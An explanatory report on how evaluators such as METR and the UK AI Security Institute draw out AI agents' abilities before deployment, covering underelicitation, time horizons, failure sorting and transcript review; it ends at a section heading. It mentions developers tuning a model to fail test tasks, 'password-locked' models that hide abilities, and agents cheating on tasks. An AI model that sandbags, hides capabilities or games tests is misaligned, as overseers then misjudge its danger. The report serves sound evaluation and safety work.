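# Elicitation effort and underelicitation in pre-deployment tests of AI autonomy and dangerous capabilities

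## What elicitation is and why a test can understate a model

Elicitation is the work done after an AI model's training to bring out what it can do. People write better prompts, connect the model to tools such as a command line, build a program around it that manages long jobs, train it a little further on the kind of task in question (fine-tuning), or let it use more computation on each answer. Developers do this to make better products. Evaluators do it to find out, preferably before release, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A model with poor prompts and tools will fail at tasks that it would manage with good ones. Testing with too little elicitation is called underelicitation, and its effect may be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which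 elicitation improved models about as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

### What the tests measure and who runs them

Dangerous-capability tests measure abilities that could contribute to severe harm. *FUSE* (2026), a paper proposing a common framework for such tests, distinguishes them from general safety tests and traces their development from early proposals on extreme risks to tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation (an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there) and self-reasoning. Autonomy tests measure how much complicated computer work an AI system can finish without help. The two kinds overlap, since a system that can attack a network unaided would score on both, but they are still worth keeping apart. The evaluation nonprofit METR says its autonomy tasks measure something like the "ability to autonomously do engineering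 and research at human professional level", and concedes that they are not closely tied to particular threats. A high score on them is a warning about general competence, but it does not show whether the system could carry out any specific harmful plan.

Three testing bodies matter most for what follows.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI systems are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded by donations, including from AISI, and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a good deal of free model access from them.

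UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, has tested frontier systems (those at or near the leading edge) since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the subjects of these tests as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, effects on society, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The institute said in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its results are not "government safety certificates".

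The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation". By November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was using a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's evaluations up to the summer of 2026 carry the earlier names. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them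 on unreleased models. Developers often supply it with versions whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, which matters for elicitation because a refusal gives the tester little information about whether the model could have done the task.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it act, engineers write a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a prompt with the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output, called the observation, to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next action. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

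This program is called the scaffold, and the model and scaffold together form an agent. Some scaffolds do little more than pass commands back and forth. Others tell the model to plan before acting, generate several candidate actions and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

Two limits on text affect what an agent can do. The first is the model's context limit, the number of tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of a word) that it can take in at one time. A job with hundreds of steps can exceed that limit. The scaffold then has to drop old material or replace it with a summary, a technique known as context compaction, and a bad summary may omit a detail that the task depends on. The second is the token budget, the maximum number of tokens that the agent may process in one whole attempt. The evaluator sets this budget, based largely on cost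 and how long the run may last.

Scoring is usually automatic. AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system, so a simple comparison shows whether it succeeded. The scaffold, task environments, limits and scoring code together make up the harness. Evaluators increasingly share this software. With *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of its task suite, METR moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. A model's score also depends on the program around it. For example, METR left some older models, including GPT-3, out of the revision because they couldn't have used the scaffold's tools at all without significant changes to the scaffold.

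### One model, three scores

Suppose that an evaluator gives the same model the same twenty tasks in three setups. The numbers are invented.

| Setup | Scaffold | Token budget per attempt | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Command line only; the run stops when the context is full | 200,000 | 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Tuned | Command line, context compaction, a running count of tokens left | 2 million | 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
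| Tuned, with retries | As in the tuned setup | 2 million | 5, and one success is enough | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The model is the same in every row. In the bare setup, the agent failed four tasks because the run ended while it was still making progress, and it solved them with the extra text and the summaries. The retries then added three tasks that the tuned agent solves on only some attempts. How much larger budgets help real models has to be measured by experiment. "The model scores 50%" is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup, and so is a comparison between two models that different teams tested in different setups.

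If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 50%, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. The odds vary by task, though. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few retries would mostly help with the tasks that had mixed results. But each task was run only a handful of times, so the agent may still have a small chance of solving some that it never solved. METR now makes six runs per task, and an agent with a 5% chance of success on each run would fail all six about 74% of the time. In fifty attempts, the same agent would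 have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

The number an evaluator should report depends on the danger being tested. An attacker who can spend all night trying to break into a server undetected needs only one success, while one whose first mistake raises an alarm has only one attempt. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on testing practice, recommends allowing many attempts where the threat model (the account of who might do harm, and how) warrants it.

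### The 50% time horizon

Percentages have another weakness, which is that they depend on how hard the tasks happen to be. METR's main measure of autonomy puts a scale under them. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks ranging from one second to thirty hours. They paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, ran each agent about eight times on every task, and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

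success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is 1/2, whatever b may be.

An agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour, because the formula equals 0.8 when 1 + t/4 = 1.25. This agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. In general, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to values of b between roughly 0.8 and 1.

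The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time for which an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The horizon doesn't cover all work, because the tasks are tidy and come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times come from people new to the problem, who are slower than a professional doing familiar work. When METR added its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

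In the original formula both h and b carry the subscript "agent", so the horizon, like a percentage score, describes the model together with its scaffold. The horizon is also sensitive to prompting. If better prompts lift the agent in the example from 50% to 67% on four-hour tasks, and the whole curve shifts with b unchanged, its horizon doubles to eight hours.

### The elicitation gap and the cost of errors

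The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's tested performance and what it could achieve with more elicitation. It can't be measured directly because nobody knows the best achievable performance. If a second team works harder and gets a higher score, the gap in the first test was at least the difference between the two scores. AISI says that how fully tests can bring out a system's capabilities is an open scientific question. In *Early lessons*, it says it has "a long way to go" before it can claim to come close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach.

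Understating a model's abilities is more serious in a judgement about danger than in a product comparison, because many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities. Completing a dangerous task without cheating shows that an agent has the ability, but failing can mean either that the model lacks it or that the tester did not find a way to draw it out. A developer who takes failure as evidence of safety assumes the first explanation. *Declare and Justify* (2024) counts adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind any regulation based on tests, and argues that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified. It recommends that regulators require a halt to development where the justification is inadequate.

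METR (2024) gives three reasons for measuring what a model could do with plausible enhancement, rather than what it does as it stands. First, someone may fine-tune or otherwise modify the model, for instance after stealing it or because the developer has published it. Second, even if nobody can modify the model, users will try a great many prompts and tools once it is widely deployed, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what they will discover. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator works to raise the score.

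The common view is that testers should put as much effort into elicitation as the people they are worried about would. AISI tries to do this, using more specialised elicitation where the concern is a well-resourced attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from one developer, which says the resources spent on elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The review gave the policy 75% on this criterion and asked what resources the developer was assuming those actors to have. That seems the right complaint, since without a figure an outsider cannot check whether the effort matched.

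The match can also be temporary. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* notes that better scaffolds or further training could make a published model much more dangerous over time, and that a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as conditions change.

Time also limits elicitation. AISI's pilot scheme had three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, one to two weeks of testing with manual elicitation, and several weeks of intensive work with experts. Worrying results in one tier trigger the next. If the quick tests understate what a model can do, they may never trigger the more careful ones, a problem AISI names as an open question.

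Overstating a model's capabilities also has drawbacks. A developer may delay or restrict a useful product for no gain in safety, and people who have seen several false alarms will probably take the next warning less seriously. Elicitation can itself cause overstatement. If evaluators tune an agent on the same tasks they use for the final score, they may measure how well the agent fits those tasks, so AISI keeps tuning and scoring tasks separate. METR's method of forgiving failures that look easy to fix can also overestimate a model if the evaluator forgives the wrong ones. Elicitation also takes labour, and a team can always try one more prompt. As a compromise, METR says it aims to estimate the capabilities that moderate effort would probably reach, using a small experienced team for about a month.

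## Written procedures for tuning an agent before a test

Two teams can apply the same "moderate effort" only if someone has written down what it consists of. METR attempted this in March 2024 with its *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, a procedure for preparing an agent, dealing with its mistakes and deciding when to stop. METR wrote it for general autonomy, but the method would work for other abilities too. The main idea is to save labour by doing some basic tuning, observing how the agent fails, and then disregarding the failures that a little more work would clearly have removed, without first doing all of that work.

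### Preparing the agent

The evaluator begins by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. At a minimum, the agent needs a command line whose output it can read, room to reason in writing before it acts (chain-of-thought), and a way to manage tasks that exceed its context limit. METR provides baseline agents but expects AI companies to have much better ones, such as agents with better web browsing or more computation per action. METR's minimum standard is that a new model should not be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basic skills such as using a tool in the right format. A team with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the strongest. It can either run several and keep the best, or explain why it expects the ones it chose to do best.

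The team tunes the agent on a development set and scores it on a separate test set. In the example protocol that accompanies the guidelines, METR suggests tuning on its public tasks and scoring on its unpublished ones. It also advises teams to write extra tasks for training, to supplement the development set. The protocol sets a minimum token budget of twice the cost of the human labour that the task requires. If a professional would need eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent should get at least $1,600 worth of computation.

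### Sorting the failures

Next the team reads the failed runs on the development set, picks out the most important causes and assigns each to one of three classes. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works across tasks. A real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand that might make the agent worse at other tasks. The examples and treatments below come from METR.

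| Class | Examples | During tuning | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | Fix or patch every one | Fix or patch every one |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the run; it forgets the goal | Make an honest attempt to fix the cause | Leave as a failure, unless the team decided during tuning to patch this type |
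| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads an unusual website; the agent overuses one tool | Fix the cause, or decide to patch this type | Patch if the team decided to during tuning; otherwise leave as a failure |

Failures caused by bugs count as spurious, whether the bug is in the agent, the task or the machines running the test. An automatic scorer may mark a correct answer wrong. A website may block the agent as a bot, even though it let in the people who tried the same task. The agent's interactive session may expire while it waits in a queue for the model to become free.

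Bad habits in the model are harder to classify. METR gives three signs that one is spurious: an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to recognise it with high accuracy, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, if an agent always assumes a task must be easier than it looks, some training or a line in the prompt may correct the habit. But an agent has a real weakness if its estimates of token use are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, because no single correction would help.

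The same logic applies to missing information. If an agent fails because it lacks today's date or a description of its own scaffold, the failure is spurious, because the evaluator can add that information to every prompt. This doesn't cover failures that only a hint for one task would fix. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one web page, METR classes the failure as a tradeoff, because special code for that page would fit the agent to the test without making it any better at browsing.

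### When tuning stops and scoring begins

The team repeats this cycle until it has fixed or patched every spurious failure on the development set. Before stopping, it must also have addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the five most important causes. A real failure counts as addressed if the team tried to fix it, even if the attempt failed.

This stopping rule is unusually concrete, but it limits how many kinds of failure the team works on and does little to specify how much effort each kind gets. It also depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds. "Bad at browsing the web" could be one cause of failure or five, and a team that counts it as five can stop much sooner.

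An evaluator can forgive a failure on the test set in three ways: fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the failure and let the agent carry on, or count the run as a success. Counting it as a success takes the least work but is also the most generous to the agent. Suppose ten runs end early because the model refuses, and the agent would have solved half of those tasks if it had continued. Counting all ten as successes adds ten to the total, while rerunning them without the refusals would add about five. Rerunning is clearly better where the budget allows it.

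A third party can review the result by reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of each run. Every failed run needs a summary of what went wrong. The reviewer checks that the failure was real or a tradeoff, and that the team had an acceptable reason for leaving it. The reason may be that the failure never came up on the development set, that the team tried to fix it and couldn't, that a fix that worked in tuning didn't carry over, or that the failure remained after the team had dealt with the five biggest causes. Under METR's wording, a failure passes if it meets either condition, but the procedure only makes sense if both are required. Otherwise, a team could leave a simple bug in place because it first appeared on the test set.

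### Checks and the final declaration

METR lists several warning signs to look for afterwards. Success rates should start near 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Poor results on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard ones suggest a lucky guess can score well. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one ten-point task would be surprising and might mean the instructions have two plausible readings or the agent sometimes crashes. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the team may have overfitted the agent. In that case, METR recommends also scoring a less heavily tuned agent to see whether the extra tuning lowered the test score.

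Some variation is normal. METR found large differences between repeated runs of the same agent with the same prompts. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is below some threshold, but the confidence interval still includes that threshold, the protocol lets the developer either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval no longer includes it, with a statistical correction for deciding when to stop based on the results.

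The rules are deliberately stricter for an evaluator who wants to strike out a success, since a developer testing its own model usually has an interest in a low score. The team may alter and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if new human attempts show that it is much easier than the original ones indicated. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, the team needs specific evidence beyond a high score, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. If reruns and exclusions for spurious failures significantly lower the total, METR regards that as evidence of gaming.

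The team should then check the whole procedure by running it on a reference model whose abilities it already knows, such as GPT-4, and seeing whether the score is about right. METR planned to publish a specific expected score after completing a full trial. It also suggests, as an optional step, trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide its abilities until it sees a password.

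Finally, the evaluators write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added for missed ability is large enough. METR does not ask them to promise that no such improvement exists. If another team tried 100 strategies, one might well produce a large gain within a week, and nobody could rule that out in advance. METR phrases the standard as a question: "could another team rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks?"

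This makes the declaration possible to sign, but a team that has never heard of a technique in common use elsewhere could sign it in good faith. Ideally, METR would deal with this by having a second team try to raise the score, and by comparing the projected performance with what the agent later achieves. Both checks take time that a developer close to release may not have. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests a quicker check, using the same prompts and scaffold on a general benchmark such as SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems. A good score is some evidence that the team knows how to build an agent, but only while the benchmark can still separate good agents from mediocre ones. The check wouldn't reveal a gap in, say, the team's knowledge of hacking tools.

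### How METR's practice has changed

METR acknowledged that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and had no experimental confirmation that the three classes are natural groups or respond to tuning as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources* page labels the collection version 0.1. It allows a month for elicitation, a figure based on hope rather than measurement. METR had in mind a budget of a few million dollars for the full protocol.

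METR later used the classes to sort failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It has since changed both its software and its scoring. Inspect replaced Vivaria, which METR had built in-house in 2023. The 2024 protocol calculated a time horizon by adding up success rates over bands of task length, whereas METR now uses a fitted curve. In February 2026, METR also published time-horizon measurements that used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, as scaffolds. One concern in the original guidelines was that companies would have significantly better agents than METR could offer. If the evaluator can test with the developer's own product, it no longer has to guess how far behind its own scaffold is. However, the product's designers may have had different tasks in mind, so it still may not be the best scaffold for the test.

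### AISI's protocol and its checklist

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote its protocol because its teams were using inconsistent methods, and lessons from one model or subject often failed to transfer to another. Over two months, its Science of Evaluations team standardised how the institute runs elicitation experiments, then summarised the result in a 16 July 2025 post in the institute's *Science of Evaluations* series. METR's guidelines are mostly about what to do with each failure, while AISI's checklist treats elicitation as an experiment in which the researcher changes a prompt or scaffold and measures the effect on the score.

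Measuring the effect of tuning requires a baseline, since a tuned agent's score of 50% may owe a great deal to the tuning or nothing at all. The checklist also includes identifying a specific type of analysis and running a pilot study, which can reveal a broken tool after ten runs instead of a thousand. It also covers data leakage, in which information about the scoring tasks gets into the tuning, for instance because a researcher read them while writing the prompt. The last item is distribution shift, in which the tuning tasks differ in kind from the scoring tasks, so an improvement on one set may not carry over to the other.

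UK AISI has its researchers report negative as well as positive results, in a consistent format. The institute says it does this to avoid duplicated work and refine its methods. Reporting negative results also helps readers judge whether an apparent improvement is due to chance. If a team tries twenty prompts that make no difference, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, the chance that at least one will appear to help is 64%. A list of sensible techniques that failed is also some evidence, though far from proof, that the score is close to the model's limit.

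The rest of the checklist concerns what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that could help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms and has set up a working group to coordinate them. In late 2024, it also offered to buy or license state-of-the-art scaffolds from outside developers, so that weak scaffolding would not lead it to underestimate models.

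UK AISI also explains what matching effort to an attacker involves. Malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in their access to computing power for expensive methods such as several agents working together. A lone amateur typing into a chat window would get less out of a model than a well-funded group with its own engineers, and an evaluator could report a score for each. But AISI doesn't specify hours, token counts or sums of money for either type of user in its account of the protocol.

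### Guidance from the international network and CAISI

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some of the missing numbers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union, wrote it for outside evaluators. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate groups: two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail. It also recommends that evaluators not look at the scoring items until tuning is over, and calls neglecting this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

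The rule makes scores less precise when tasks are scarce, as they are in tests of agents. With 170 tasks, the size of METR's original time-horizon suite, a 20% share leaves 34 for scoring. If an agent solves half of them, with one run per task, the standard error is about 8.6 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points if all 170 were scored. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For a small suite of long tasks, it may be better to tune on cheaper tasks of the same kind and save most of the expensive ones for scoring.

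The network also asks evaluators to record every change they make, the reason for it, its effect on the results, and any settings they tried and discarded. They should also record how the model was run, because providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. To catch a degraded copy, evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This check resembles METR's trial on a reference model, but it tests the copy being evaluated and takes far fewer resources.

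The document does not cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them. For agent tests, it directs readers to several other works, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, a set of draft guidelines. Governments were still recommending METR's "reasoned guesses" to new evaluators more than two years after METR published them. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the NIST draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft guidelines are voluntary, cover agents as well as language models, and draw on CAISI's work with leading American AI organisations.

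### Who decides how much effort is enough

| Body | Who sets the effort | Size of the effort | When tuning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The evaluator, within METR's general aims | A small experienced team, about a month | After fixing all spurious failures and addressing either all major types or the top five causes |
| UK AISI | AISI, with particular malicious actors in mind | No published figure | No fixed point; researchers try to exhaust useful prompting techniques |
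| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | The evaluator, according to the purpose of the test | No figure; depends on the budget | No fixed point; the evaluator documents what it tried |

In each case, the testers themselves decide when they have done enough. NIST's guidelines would not change this, because they are voluntary. An outside reviewer can at least check whether a team followed METR's rule, by counting the types of failure and reading what the team did about them. But the rule isn't tied to the threat, since the top five causes of failure are the same whether the evaluator is worried about a teenager or an intelligence agency. AISI's approach is tied to the threat, but there are no published figures to check.

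An evaluator could combine the two by stating the attacker's presumed resources in engineer-weeks and dollars, then tuning until it either satisfies METR's rule or has spent the equivalent. The records that AISI and the network recommend would also allow a simpler rule based on diminishing returns, such as stopping after ten successive changes have failed to raise the score on the tuning tasks. Tuning could still stop too early, because the eleventh change might raise the score, but readers could see from the records how the gains had diminished.

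### How much a judgement can move the score

METR's method depends on sorting failures correctly, and its lists show how difficult that is. METR classifies giving up with plenty of token budget left as a spurious failure, but giving up on a particular approach too easily as a tradeoff. Ignoring most of the available tools is spurious, but choosing the wrong tool "in general" is a tradeoff. METR lists difficulty fitting a long job into the context limit as a real failure and a summary that omits something important as a tradeoff, although both could describe the same run. Two careful reviewers could easily classify the same failure differently, and the classification determines whether the run counts.

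The signs METR offers are only partly helpful, because they mostly concern whether a mistake is easy to recognise, which is not the same as being easy to train away. Whether mistakes go in the same direction is a better guide, but establishing this takes many runs. If an agent's errors are equally likely to go either way, three of them will all go the same way a quarter of the time. The classes of failure can also go out of date. Some failures that had no obvious fix in March 2024 may have one now that better tools for context compaction are available, and an evaluator who still followed the old list would underestimate the model's capabilities.

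METR accepts the risk of forgiving too many failures as well as the risk of treating a spurious failure as real, which understates the model's capabilities. Even perfect sorting of failures into real and spurious can't correct for some weaknesses, because they never appear as a distinct failure. For example, an agent might plan slightly worse throughout a run than it would with better prompts, and no reviewer could identify the step where it went wrong.

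The scoring formula from 2024 gives an idea of the size of the effect. METR grouped tasks into bands, with each band covering tasks four times as long as the one before: 1 to 4 minutes, 4 to 16 minutes, and so on. It averaged the agent's success rate within each band, added the averages to get a total L, and converted this into a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

A hypothetical agent succeeds on all the tasks in the shortest band, 90% in the next, 60% in the third (up to about an hour), 30% in the fourth (roughly one to four hours) and none beyond that. L is 2.8, and the horizon is about 48 minutes. If the fourth band consists of ten runs, and a second reviewer judges two of the seven failures spurious and counts them as successes, the band's success rate rises to 50%, L to 3.0 and the horizon to 64 minutes.

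METR had suggested a one-hour horizon as a very conservative threshold. Below it, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. A disagreement over two transcripts would be enough to move this agent across the threshold. Any change of 0.5 in L doubles the horizon, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. METR's newer curve works differently, but it is also built from runs that somebody has marked as successes or failures.

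METR's rules also bias scores upwards, since they make it much easier to discount a failure than a success. This is sensible when the purpose is to rule out danger, but less suitable for comparing models, because a model that fails mainly through refusals and formatting mistakes will gain more than one that fails through bad reasoning. Two teams could also follow the rules, agree about every failure and still report different scores, because evaluators may choose whether to patch tradeoffs.

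An evaluator can reduce this problem with fairly little effort. It can have two people sort the same transcripts independently and publish how often they agree. It can also rerun corrected tasks rather than assume that the agent would have succeeded, and report the score with and without the forgiven failures. The sorting hardly matters to the decision unless the threshold falls between those two scores. In that case, the safety judgement depends on how someone read a handful of runs, and the people relying on it should know that.

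## Reviews of individual runs for fixable failures, broken tasks and cheating

A score records how many runs passed, but someone has to read the transcripts to find out why a run failed or whether a pass was genuine. If two agents each solve 40% of tasks, one may have tried everything it could on the rest, while the other refused to start half of them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add that pass-or-fail scores can hide dangerous actions by the agent and recurring failures that make a test a poor guide to real use.

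Evaluators who read transcripts may raise their estimate of an agent's ability if they find failures caused by broken software or poor tuning, or lower it if they find successes obtained by cheating.

### METR's review of GPT-4o

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 77 tasks, ranging from a one-minute Wikipedia question to a data-cleaning job that METR listed at about 23 hours of human work. METR used a simple agent with a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers, and ran it ten times on each task. The agent performed about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task, although the error bars were large.

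METR then had trained annotators read 152 of the failed runs and pick out the most important mistake in each. Under its guidelines, METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious (51%), 6 as tradeoffs (4%) and 68 as real (45%). About half the failures therefore seemed to have a cause that better scaffolding or fine-tuning could remove without task-specific code.

METR also sorted the mistakes by type:

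| Type of mistake | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning: the agent draws an invalid conclusion about what to do next | 43 | 28% |
| Bad plan: the overall approach has an important flaw | 25 | 16% |
| Early return: the agent submits long before its tokens run out, without enough information | 18 | 12% |
| Bad code: the code has syntax errors or does not do what the agent intended | 15 | 10% |
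| Misread observation: for example, the agent thinks a failed script has worked | 12 | 8% |
| Twelve other types | 39 | 26% |

Some of the mistakes look very easy to correct. On one of the easiest tasks, the agent had to find the word behind a hash, a string of characters computed from the word. It wrote a program to search for the answer, made a single attempt, and then submitted "fence", apparently at random. In another run, the agent put so much blank space into a command that the run broke. METR called this failure spurious because ordinary error handling in the scaffold would have dealt with it.

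But METR also said it knew of no simple change (a few hours' work) that would substantially improve the agent. The 51% is therefore mostly a prediction of what longer work on the scaffold or some fine-tuning would achieve, and METR checked it only on a small scale.

### The patching trial

For that check, METR chose ten failed runs from five tasks. In each, the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support, often just before submitting an answer. METR picked this mistake partly because a weaker model, GPT-4-Turbo, could recognise it. GPT-4-Turbo spotted the mistake in all 20 examples METR showed it, though this doesn't measure how often it would have wrongly flagged a sound action.

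METR rewound each run to the moment of the mistake and sampled several possible next actions from the agent. It took the first one without the mistake, let the run continue, and repeated this whenever the mistake came back. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. The other six still failed, so removing the most important mistake from a run may only reveal another one. Three of the six got stuck repeating the same command, or slight variations on it, until they reached the token limit.

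As a rough illustration of these results, suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs. If 51% of its 60 failures are spurious, about 31 runs failed for reasons that look fixable. If fixing the causes turns 4 in 10 of those runs, or about 12, into successes, the agent's score rises from 40% to about 52%. Counting every spurious failure as a success, the most generous treatment in METR's guidelines, would raise it to 71%.

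The 52% figure is only an illustration, because it applies the success rate of ten hand-picked runs after patching to every kind of spurious failure. METR took those runs from tasks it already knew were prone to such failures, and it patched a single type of mistake that it expected to be easy to fix. Even if the runs had been a random sample, four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, which would put the final score between 44% and 63%.

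METR also doesn't describe a comparison group of runs repeated without the patches. If the agent would normally solve these tasks on one attempt in five, running the ten again unpatched would have produced about two successes. A permanent fix could also affect runs that already succeed. For example, an instruction to double-check every conclusion uses tokens that some runs need for the task itself. But more work might remove some of the failures that METR called real, and then 52% would be too low.

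METR has since reviewed failed runs by OpenAI's o1, and METR also checked whether it was underestimating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Faults in the harness and the tasks

Some failures have nothing to do with the model. The commonest faults leave recognisable traces:

| Fault | What the transcript shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated prompt: the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | The agent solves the wrong problem, or asks for details that the evaluator thought it had | Protect the instructions from cutting, then rerun |
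| Wrong scoring: the scorer rejects a correct answer or accepts a wrong one | The answer and the recorded score disagree | Correct the scorer and rescore the saved answers |
| Missing resource: a file, software package or server is absent | Every model gets the same "not found" error | Restore it, confirm that the task is solvable, then rerun |
| Rate limit: the model's provider rejects requests above a certain frequency | Errors or empty replies, bunched together in time | Wait and retry automatically; rerun the affected tasks |
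| Timeout: the harness stops a command that is still working | The record breaks off in the middle of a long calculation | Raise the limit or tell the agent about it, then rerun |

Wrong scoring is the easiest of these faults to fix, because the evaluator can rescore the work the agent has already done. The other faults require new runs, since nobody knows what the agent would have done without them. A fault that affects every model equally lowers all the scores but may not change the ranking. If it affects only some models, as when a tool expects commands in a format that one developer's models rarely use, it also distorts the comparison between models.

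Good design prevents some of these problems. When a transcript grew too long for the context limit, the scaffold in METR's GPT-4o test cut the middle and always kept the task instructions, the first few actions and the latest ones. METR also discarded the runs that ended in errors unrelated to the agent, which were less than 3% of the total.

When every agent fails a task, an evaluator can show that the task is hard rather than broken by having a person solve it in the same environment. METR's contractors worked in the same environments as its agents, but there is less of this evidence for the hardest tasks. When METR revised its time-horizon suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

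The suite had already been used for published results before that revision. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the suite in total, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had mistakes or agents could easily cheat. METR also updated the human time estimates for some tasks.

Repairs also take up much of the time in a test. According to METR, the roughly 1,000 runs in a time-horizon measurement should take about a day, but the infrastructure often breaks or tasks need fixing, and the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens.

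A bug can raise scores too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents across many tests, searched its transcripts with an automated tool and found that an agent in the official software for a test called TAU-bench had worked examples in its prompt, some of which were actual questions from the test. The team had already finished running the agent and had to remove it from the analysis. An agent with answers in its prompt may behave normally, so a reviewer looking only for error messages would miss this.

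### AISI's review of 6,390 transcripts

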